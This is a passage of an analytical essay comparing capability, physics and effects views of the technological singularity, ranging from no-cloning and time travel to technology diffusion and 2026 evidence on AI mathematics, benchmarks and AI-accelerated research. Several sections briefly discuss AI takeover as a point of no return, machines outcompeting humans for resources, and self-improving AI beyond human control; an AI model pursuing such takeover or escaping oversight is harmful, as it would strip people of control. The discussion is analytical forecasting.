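His second example is newer. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. A simple version of the proof considers a particle with two basic states, 0 and 1. A copier would have to turn 0 into the pair 00 and 1 into the pair 11. Quantum mechanics also allows the particle to be in an equal combination of 0 and 1, and the equations are linear, meaning that the result for a combination is the same combination of the separate results. The copier therefore produces

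(00 + 11) / √2

whereas two genuine copies of the original would be

(00 + 01 + 10 + 11) / 2

Measurements of the two particles always agree in the first case, but only half the time in the second. So the machine has failed to make a copy, and better engineering would not fix it.

The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, but nobody noticed this consequence of quantum mechanics for more than fifty years. Nielsen took this as evidence that we don't know what the laws of physics allow. Existing theories may imply other limits that we haven't noticed yet. He was responding to a common argument, which he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, that forecasting is pointless because anything the laws allow will become possible after the singularity.

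Some of Nielsen's limits come from mathematics rather than physics. No program can correctly sort all topological spaces (roughly, shapes that may be stretched but not torn) into types. Another limit involves a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of a network of simple logic gates. A computer can work through the gates in order, but the network can be enormous because it is specified by a short recipe that gives each gate's connections when supplied with its number. If the numbers have 300 binary digits, the recipe may be quite short and the network can have about 10⁹⁰ gates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

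Nielsen wrote that nobody can solve this problem efficiently, on either an ordinary or a quantum computer, and that this has been proved. He was right about ordinary computers, on which any method takes exponentially long in the hardest cases. Nearly all experts believe that quantum computers can't solve it efficiently either, but nobody has proved it. A superhuman AI with a quantum computer would very probably face the same limit, which is a slightly weaker prediction than Nielsen's.

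Vinge accepted the general point. He had once suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that a human can state and objectively measure, and had then asked what humans would do next. Nielsen's examples persuaded him that some clear goals are unattainable, although he still expected extreme successes elsewhere.

### From physics to human affairs

Nielsen admitted that the limits he described were "arguably not so interesting", and wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. Forecasters already find this hard in existing societies. He added that understanding something doesn't always make it predictable.

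Physical laws allow nearly every society people can imagine, so knowing them is little help in predicting which one will come about. The Roman Empire, the Black Death and the introduction of the weekend all took place under the same laws. Someone in 1900 with a complete and correct theory of physics could have ruled out a perpetual motion machine, but could not have used the theory to predict the First World War.

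Some physical limits have political consequences. Light takes between about three and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so no mind on Earth, however intelligent, could control a factory on Mars from second to second. Sending a question to the nearest star beyond the Sun and getting an answer would take more than eight years. If a superhuman civilisation spreads to other stars, its colonies will therefore have to make most urgent decisions themselves, whatever the colonists want.

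Secrets are another example. Suppose two people share a list of random numbers as long as their message, use it once to scramble the message, and then destroy the list. The scrambled text contains no information about the original beyond its length, so greater intelligence wouldn't help an eavesdropper read it. A superhuman eavesdropper would probably realize, though, that she could still bribe one of the two people or guess what they were likely to say.

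### The same test for time travel

In a 2007 talk, Vinge considered what the future might look like if the singularity did not happen. His scenarios also assumed, separately, that nobody would invent faster-than-light travel. Vinge evidently thought that faster-than-light travel could upset a forecast even without superhuman minds, and he didn't include it in the singularity. Since special relativity links faster-than-light signals to messages into the past, his distinction also separates time machines from superhuman AI.

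The table compares some forecasts that people could make today. The middle column assumes that the superhuman AI doesn't build a time machine.

| Forecast | After superhuman AI | After unlimited time travel |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends a message into the past | Holds | Fails |
| Nothing from Earth reaches a star before light does | Holds | Fails |
| Nobody copies unknown quantum states | Holds | Fails on Deutsch's model |
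| Nobody finds a method that sorts all topological spaces | Holds | Probably fails for many kinds of space, if the loop has no size limit |
| Nobody solves large cases of Succinct Circuit Value quickly | Very probably holds | Probably holds for loops of reasonable size |
| The most powerful decision-makers have human motives | Doubtful | Holds |
| Today's political and economic institutions survive | Doubtful | Doubtful |

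If travel to any past date were possible, the limit on expansion would no longer hold, even if no spaceship could outrun light. A crew could take ten thousand years to reach a distant star, then go back ten thousand years and arrive on the day it left. The ban on copying unknown quantum states would also fail under David Deutsch's model of time loops. In that model, a loop's output depends nonlinearly on its input, so the 1982 proof of the ban doesn't apply. Todd Brun, Mark Wilde and Andreas Winter showed in 2013 that such a loop could copy unknown states to any desired accuracy.

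Many other physical predictions, such as the melting point of iron, would still hold. Losing the assumption that causes come before their effects would matter more, because nearly all forecasting works out what present conditions will lead to. With a time machine in use, next century's events might partly explain tomorrow's.

Yet time travel would also allow better forecasts than any we have now. If history has to be consistent, an honest traveller who brings back next year's newspaper is never wrong. Voters might read the election result and try to change it, but the printed result already reflects whatever they did. Nielsen's standard is whether some outcomes are more likely than others, and here one outcome would be certain. If travellers could instead rewrite history, the newspaper would describe a version of next year that might never happen.

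Before the traveller arrives, however, there may be no way to predict what the newspaper will report, because history could be consistent whichever winner the newspaper names. The same problem arose with the billiard balls in the wormhole calculations. Quantum mechanics already keeps forecasters from being certain, but it gives them exact odds. They might not have even those odds with a time loop. Deutsch's model restores them in many cases, but in some it allows more than one set of probabilities and doesn't determine which applies.

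These two failures of prediction seem to differ in kind. When humans fail to predict a superhuman AI, a better mind might succeed, and the AI itself may know what it intends to do tomorrow. When time travel lets the laws of physics allow several histories without giving their odds, a superhuman AI can predict no better than a human, because there is nothing further to know. Superhuman AI is like a black hole's event horizon, while this sort of time travel is closer to the singularity itself.

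The physics view has the better case on this test, provided that time loops have several possible histories and travellers can reach any date. Judged by the laws of nature, superhuman AI would change prediction only in degree. The change might feel greater to people. If Vinge's strong claim is right, they would lack the concepts to describe what was happening to them, even though the machines would have those concepts.

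Superhuman AI may well make more of ordinary life unpredictable than a time machine would, even if it left the laws of physics unchanged. In a world that was otherwise the same, people would still control the time machine. Some would bet on horse races, others would visit dead relatives, and governments would try to keep the machine for themselves. A novelist could write about these people fairly convincingly because she would know what they wanted. If she wrote about a world with superhuman AI, she could still assume that causes came before effects, but she might not know what any of the main characters wanted.

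## Whether superhuman AI counts before its effects have spread

A novelist would lose track of her characters' motives only once superhuman AI had begun to run things. Suppose that, before then, a laboratory finishes a machine that outdoes the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The machine runs in one building with no connection to any outside network. Only a dozen people have seen it work, and the next day nobody else's life is any different. Has the singularity happened yet?

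On the capability view, the singularity happened on Monday. On the physics view, it hasn't happened, and the machine's success is no reason to think it will. On the effects view, it hasn't happened yet, and it never will if somebody switches the machine off permanently on Wednesday.

### Max More's Surge

In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Max More argued that a superintelligence would change the world gradually. He doubted that AI would jump quickly from the human level to far above it, since human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to raise it. But he wrote that "even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous."

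More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" for practical reasons. A superintelligence would need money, as well as people, companies and other machines to act on its ideas. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Most of the time it would have to work at the pace of slower organisations, because these would still dominate the economy. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, he noted, because they first had to redesign their procedures. He thought that a few superfast minds would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but no radical break.

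Waiting for experiments would be a bigger handicap for a faster mind. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considered a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It can think longer about each observation, but it receives fewer observations in each hour of its own time, so its decisions are better reasoned but less well informed. To a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a two-day medical test would seem to take about five and a half years.

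More's argument is weakest in assuming that the machine's partners stay slow. He said that the pace of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. Copying a program is much quicker than educating a person, so with enough chips one machine could become thousands, and these could do business with one another. More also accepted that physical changes might be fast if advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed. The Surge is a good forecast for a world in which humans own nearly all the money and do nearly all the physical work, but it becomes less convincing as machines take over more of both.

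### How a discovery gets out of the building

In the same discussion, Anders Sandberg described diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention, as typically following an S-shaped curve. At first only enthusiasts and the rich have the new device, then many people adopt it quickly, and finally nearly everyone who wants it has it. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone "yuppie-nalle", the yuppie's teddy bear. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one, and owning one no longer indicated status.

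Sandberg thought new technologies were spreading faster than old ones had, but he pointed out that this speed has to be compared with the speed of invention. If inventions build on one another and appear faster than they spread, the differences between groups will grow. Suppose the rest of the world is always L years behind the leading laboratory, and the laboratory's technology doubles in power every D years. The laboratory is then ahead by a factor of

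2^(L/D)

If technology doubles in power every ten years, a leader who is ten years ahead has technology twice as powerful as everybody else's. If it doubles every year, the same lead makes the leader's technology about a thousand times as powerful.

Hal Finney predicted something similar in one of the selected posts by Finney and colleagues. New ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, causing what he called "social shear", in which some people would push ahead, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. Robin Hanson replied that economic growth had long been limited by how fast people could absorb change, and that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. Both could be right, because the same lag would produce a much larger gap between invention and adoption if invention sped up.

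Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead of everyone else in every area, since complex projects need specialists from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. But a superhuman AI is by definition better than the best specialists in practically every field, so it might be an exception. It could do the thinking of a small nation, though it would still lack the nation's mines and factories.

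The best-known recent version of the diffusion argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish invention from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, which is the product's adoption. In an example from Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

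In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. Their reasoning also covers self-improving AI, because a machine that can rewrite its own code still can't change its customers' habits or the law as directly. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have become obvious. They also compare AI to electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

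It is unclear how much an AI could learn before it left the laboratory. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says AI systems can learn to deal with unusual cases, but will often have to do so by performing real tasks inside real organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the future of AI, asks what would happen if systems became better at using skills learned where data is easy to collect to do other kinds of work. An AI might then be able to do most of the job when a law firm first used it, although the firm would still have to decide whether to trust it.

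Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a case very similar to the one in the building in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The essay argues that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. The version in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, says there would be no economic shock because diffusion takes decades. The essay also asks why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when somebody had built it.

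But important events in laboratories are not always obvious. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made new, heavier elements. They had almost certainly split uranium atoms, but nobody realised it for more than four years. The experiment had no effect on the economy in those years, but physicists would still say Fermi split uranium in 1934.

Slow effects also don't show that a change is ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accuses them of inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impact will be gradual. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they meant only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The reply is right that the inference is invalid, whether or not they made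 it. Farming spread across Europe at roughly a kilometre a year and took thousands of years to reach Britain, yet few changes in human life have been greater.

Farming also shows that More's standard for a singularity is stricter than that of the effects view, which requires only that the world be transformed, at whatever speed. More expected a large transformation, but wouldn't call it a singularity unless it was also sudden. If the descendants of the machine in the building rebuild the entire economy over sixty years, someone who holds the effects view can say that a singularity eventually happened, whereas More would say that there never was one.

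### Fuses and bubbles

Defenders of the capability view can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still hold that the singularity is the creation of superhuman AI, and that the later changes are its consequences. Hutter writes that people usually regard the first superintelligences as lighting "the detonation cord towards the singularity".

This comparison supports the effects view more than the capability view. People don't say a bomb has gone off when somebody lights the fuse, and if the police cut the fuse in time, there is no explosion. An ordinary safety fuse burns at about a centimetre a second, so there may be time to reach it, but detonating cord explodes along its length at about seven kilometres a second, so nobody can stop it. Comparing superhuman AI to detonating cord assumes that its effects will be fast and unstoppable, which More disputed.

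Vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space with different constants of nature expands at almost the speed of light, suggests the opposite. Suppose such a bubble formed today in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. By tomorrow it would be wider than Neptune's orbit, but people on Earth would notice nothing for about 2.5 million years. If the bubble formed more than about 16 billion light years away, the expansion of the universe would keep it from ever reaching Earth.

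On the effects view, a bubble of changed physics in Andromeda would not be a singularity until it had transformed our world, and the more distant one would never be a singularity for us. Few people who care about changes in physics would accept this. They would say that physics had already changed in Andromeda, even though the effects hadn't reached us. Time machines raise the same problem, since one could exist for years before anybody used it.

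Superhuman AI and events that change physics both begin in one place and take time to affect the rest of the world, so the delay alone doesn't distinguish them. Someone who counts the bubble as a singularity immediately, but counts AI only after its effects have spread, needs another reason for the difference.

One possible reason is that the bubble is certain to spread once it passes a certain size. A smaller bubble shrinks and disappears, because its wall takes more energy to form than its interior releases, but nothing known could stop a larger one. The effects of the machine in the building might never spread. Its owners could run out of money, a government could shut it down, or it could turn out to be useless without experiments that nobody will pay for. This is a real difference, but it concerns how likely the effects are rather than how long they take.

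Another possible reason is that the bubble has already changed the laws inside it, at least as physicists would measure them, while the laboratory obeys the same physics as its surroundings. The laboratory does contain a kind of mind that has never existed before. The capability view and the physics view already disagreed about whether that is enough, and they would still disagree if the machine's effects reached everyone instantly.

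### The view from outside and the view from inside

The effects view assumes that someone outside the place where the AI runs will eventually notice a difference. Hutter asked what observers would see if a society of software minds kept improving its own computers. He defined a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, so it matters who can observe the change.

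In what Hutter called an outward explosion, the machines convert more and more matter into computers. People outside would have to compete with them for resources and would probably lose. Fleeing might work for a while, until the machines expanded too fast for anyone to escape. In an inward explosion, the machines convert a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, as would happen if the laboratory's machine stayed in its building. At first, people outside could record the activity and replay it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later their equipment would be too slow to record it. They might still measure something crude, such as the heat, but efficiently compressed information looks exactly like random noise. He thought the process might end up looking like a black hole seen from a safe distance, and that the observers would no longer connect it with intelligence.

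The minds inside might not notice an explosion either. If their thoughts and their virtual surroundings all sped up at the same rate, their lives would feel the same as before. They would notice a difference only if they could observe the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Hutter asked, "If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?" He compared this to the old puzzle of whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there.

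Marcus Hutter thought the way to make progress was to define intelligence without referring to anyone's experience. He and his colleague Shane Legg had proposed a measure that scores a mind between 0 and 1 by averaging how well it achieves its goals across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A superhuman machine in a laboratory would have the same score whether or not anyone outside knew about it, which supports the view that superhuman AI counts before its effects have spread.

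However, a scale that stops at 1 leaves no room for infinite intelligence. Hutter showed with a chess example that an infinity on a different scale may mean little. Suppose a program's score I rises steadily and reaches 1, perfect play, after one year. On a new scale defined as

1 / (1 − I)

the score goes from 2 when I is 0.5 to 1,000 when I is 0.999, and then to infinity. The program plays the same chess on either scale. A defender of the physics view could fairly say that this infinity comes from the choice of units.

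The sealed building is a hard case for the effects view. If minds inside it ran a million times as fast as ours, they could live through a million years of history while one year passed outside. They might have wars and revolutions, and art that no human has seen. Under the effects view, no singularity would have occurred as long as nothing came out, unless "the world at large" included the inside of the building.

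### Claims that it has already happened

Damien Sullivan had the opposite case in mind when he argued on the 1998 mailing list that the singularity might be over, since he thought companies already counted as superhuman minds. In another of the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, he described the market economy as an ocean of human minds that forms huge temporary structures. One such structure landed people on the Moon, then dissolved when nobody would support it any longer. A chief executive's conscious mind isn't superhuman, but other people have done an enormous amount of work to produce the information behind each decision. Sullivan traced this to language, money, writing and law.

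Sullivan's example is firms and markets, which have transformed the world about as thoroughly as the effects view requires, though no individual in them thinks better than a human. On the capability view, this is not enough for a singularity if the ideas still come from humans. Sullivan also noticed that the result depends on what people measure. If human beings dissolved into a soup of shared thoughts, no novelist could write about them, but an economist might see only a modest rise in national income.

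A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, claims that "we are living in a slow rolling singularity already". It relies on a point of no return, after which efforts to reduce AI risks lose much of their value because an AI takeover has become inevitable. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had placed this point in the 2020s. The post places it between the mid-2010s, when a computer beat professional players at Go, and the early 2020s, because investors had by then put so much money into AI that progress would not stop again.

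A commenter objected that "there is, in fact, no singularity at this point", so nobody could look back and judge which school had predicted it correctly. The author replied that the world was on the early part of an exponential curve, and that AI's effects were overhyped for the next five years but would deserve to be called a singularity within 50 to 100. This concedes most of the objection, because a singularity that will deserve its name in 50 years is still a forecast, even if the process leading to it can no longer be reversed.

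Other commenters suggested thresholds that people could check. One was the moment when AI no longer needs human researchers to improve itself. Another commenter called the time before this "zoom", when AI speeds up its human developers, and the time after it "foom", when AI improves itself alone. There might also be a gap between the two, when people could start foom but held back. It could last a few seconds, while an engineer hesitated to press enter, or a couple of years, while the new system kept failing its safety tests. The laboratory's machine could be in this gap on Tuesday morning.

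Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim on the 1998 list: "We passed the point of no return in 1996." He believed he could create a superhuman AI in about ten years with a substantial fraction of the internet's computing power and something like the Manhattan Project. Nobody funded such a project, so the following decade would have looked the same whether he was right or wrong, which is a serious problem for any claim of this type.

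Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the most prominent claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He admitted that robots weren't walking the streets and that people still died of disease. His reasons were that the least likely scientific breakthroughs had already happened and that researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

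Fortune (2025) took Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. His essay is more cautious, distinguishing AI tools for researchers from a system that updates its own code without human help. He writes that humanity is "close to building" superintelligence, so by his own account it doesn't exist yet, and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He therefore can't have meant that a singularity had already happened on either the capability view or the effects view. His claim makes most sense as one about inevitability, like the LessWrong author's point of no return.

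### What an event horizon would require

A black hole's event horizon bounds the region from which light will never get far away, so where the horizon lies today depends on everything that will happen later, including what will fall in.

In a thought experiment, an astronaut floats in empty space while a hollow sphere of light closes in on her from all sides. The light carries as much energy as a billion Suns contain, enough to form a black hole when the sphere has shrunk to a radius of about three billion kilometres. Until the light reaches her, the sphere exerts no gravity on her, and she can't see it coming because no signal travels faster than light. The event horizon nevertheless forms at her position about five and a half hours before the light arrives, then expands to meet it. During those hours her instruments give the same readings as if she were safe, but nothing she does can save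 her.

No local test can therefore show that someone has crossed an event horizon, and if the metaphor is accurate, nothing Altman could observe in June 2025 could show that humanity had crossed one. His sentence was true only if nothing would later stop the process, such as a treaty, a war or a loss of interest. If the whole world gave up AI research in 2040 and never resumed it, the sentence would have been false when he wrote it. Many statements about history also depend on later events. As the philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out, the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, but nobody could have known that at the time.

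Physicists have a more practical test for black holes that doesn't require knowledge of the future. They look for a closed surface from which even light sent outwards converges. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that, under a few plausible assumptions, such a surface must lead to a singularity. The threshold from the LessWrong comments, an AI that no longer needs human researchers, is a reasonable counterpart. But nobody has proved that such an AI must lead to a singularity, and people might still be able to cut its power.

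Hutter used black holes more carefully. He thought a singularity might already be unavoidable, and compared society to a spaceship just outside an event horizon. The ship could escape in principle, but its engines are too weak. Near a black hole that doesn't spin, a ship one percent further from the centre than the horizon needs 99.5 percent of the speed of light to get away. Hutter said that whether society is in this position depends on how much free will people and societies have. This version describes most political situations better because it allows that a determined effort might succeed.

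The metaphor also fits badly with the rest of Altman's essay. He emphasised how normal life still felt, but an astronaut who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole feels normal too. Everything that crosses the horizon of a non-spinning black hole ends at the singularity, where gravity is far from gentle. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman's essay was trying to convince readers that things would be fine, when by default they would not be. If the comparison with an event horizon holds, the fact that life still feels normal supports neither Altman's view nor Mowshowitz's.

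### A singularity that always recedes

Altman also wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". An exponential curve looks this way from every point. Ten doublings from now, the quantity will be 1,024 times as large as it is today, and ten doublings ago it was 1/1,024 of today's size. The same ratios hold at any other date as long as the doublings continue, so the curve's shape can't show that anybody has crossed a horizon.

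Michael Lorrey, another member of the 1998 list, concluded from a similar picture that people would never reach the singularity. He saw it as the horizon of a person's view of the future. As technology made people more intelligent, they would see further ahead, and the part they couldn't understand would move further away. He thought that to some people alive in 1998, internet users were already beyond that horizon. The internet users felt ordinary and placed the superhuman in the future.

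Vinge accepted the word "horizon" for people who became superhuman themselves, and saw an advantage in it because it suggests that change continues. But he doubted that they would remain the same people. In computer systems spread over many machines, processes constantly start, divide and disappear. He thought that if some of those processes had minds as powerful as a human's, it would be hard to describe the result as "us" moving along to better things.

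Lorrey's argument also works only for people who keep up. He expected that anyone too many software generations behind would find their career and culture obsolete, and he promised them "niches and reservations". For them, the singularity would not have receded. The people outside the laboratory are in much the same position on Tuesday, because the machine has become more intelligent and they haven't.

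Even people who keep up could already be past the point of no return while the singularity still seems to lie in the future, as Lorrey expected it always would. Similarly, an astronaut who falls into a black hole still sees a dark disc in front of her after she has crossed the event horizon.

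## How far the AI of 2026 meets these conditions

Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, went further on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said. He gave no definition in the remarks that journalists quoted, so they supplied their own. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) describes the point where AI-driven progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* gives a stricter definition, which requires AI to surpass human intelligence as well as improve itself. Altman's claim could be true by ABC News' definition but false by IBTimes UK's.

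Elon Musk used the capability view. On 22 November he posted that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed people to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He didn't name a model, but he was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that an Anthropic researcher had just solved with the company's Claude model.

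The blogger Stefan Bauschard argued in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) that AI is producing new knowledge, some of which helps to build better AI, and that this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about". The loop he describes is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which Vinge had left out of his definition of the singularity by 1998.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, more cautiously forecast that "superintelligence is arriving", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. None of these four claims requires an infinity or new laws of physics.

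### Mathematics with and without known answers

On the capability view, a superhuman AI has to outdo the best humans in practically every intellectual field. AI has probably come closest in mathematics.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, which left 43 in the top tier. OpenAI's announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the company's own figure of 98 percent for this tier, or 42 of the 43 problems. A score so near the maximum can't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test, and the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

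*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI on 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. The AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture by itself, on a budget of $300 per problem, and write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent.

The drop from 98 to 3 percent shows that Astra couldn't yet produce important theorems on demand for a few hundred dollars each. It isn't evidence that people are better, because no human had solved any of the 68.

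### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis states where the zeta function equals zero, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. If the hypothesis is true, for example, a standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion (about 37.6 billion) can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

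Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's checker can check another program's work independently because it applies fixed logical rules and works nothing like a language model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written versions of the checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

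The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof himself, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He first explained why the theorems, as written in Lean, match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, since a correct proof of a different statement would not prove it. He then searched the files for hidden assumptions and ran the proof through two separate checkers, which found no errors. Alpöge's colleagues later used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed Rubinstein's checks, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

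So the proof is almost certainly right. But the Fields Medal-winning mathematician James Maynard noted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human fully understands it. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

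This is the best evidence so far for the milder of Vinge's predictions, that superhuman minds would make progress qualitatively harder to understand. But it is only one proof, and it is only a few weeks old. The shortened code is less than 0.5% of the original length, and mathematicians may well understand the argument within a year or two. Robin Hanson expected people to catch up with cleverer minds in this way.

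It is less clear whether the proof is the work of a superhuman mind. In the announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he found the right situation in which to try it. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Among other things, it linked together a very long chain of constructions, about √X for a sum with X terms. A company's ideas come from people, while many of the decisive ideas here came from a machine, but a human expert had pointed it at the right problem.

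### Where the models still fall short

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret than its mathematics. This test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 percent with another. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

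The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score may be fairer for comparing it with people, since human players keep their memories between moves without writing anything down. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

But that baseline measures a typical successful player, not the best humans. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. It also says that its games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

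OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on the model as the moment when somebody created AGI, as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, disputed within days that Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). Even if Brockman is right, AGI only has to match people, while the capability view requires a machine that surpasses the best of them.

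METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to paid work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The latest edition of this work is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including Astra, have a horizon of about one working week, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

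A model with a horizon of one week still fails half the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. Most of the tasks also have results that a computer can check, and companies can train models intensively on such work.

METR therefore added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

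Studies of real research support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Stronger models have come out since.

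Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. In his data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks that AI handles reliably are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. The length of real OpenAI tasks that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam admits that he has little comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be used differently.

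The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk differently, pointing out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a good objection to calling AI superhuman at everything, but driving is not an intellectual field, so it doesn't show that the capability view's condition is unmet. The failures of judgement do show this, because choosing a research question and recognising a good argument are part of practically every intellectual field, and a machine that does them worse than ordinary professionals isn't better than the best humans. On the evidence so far, AI is superhuman in some parts of mathematics and programming, but Musk's announcement is premature.

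### How much AI speeds up its own development

David Chalmers's stricter definition of a singularity requires an intelligence explosion, so it matters how much existing AI contributes to developing new AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. At the time, the company had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of AI development.

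Newer evidence from outsiders points to a larger speed-up. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that is right, Anthropic without its AI would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace.

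There are good reasons to be cautious about this estimate. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. METR also thought that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR gave very little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

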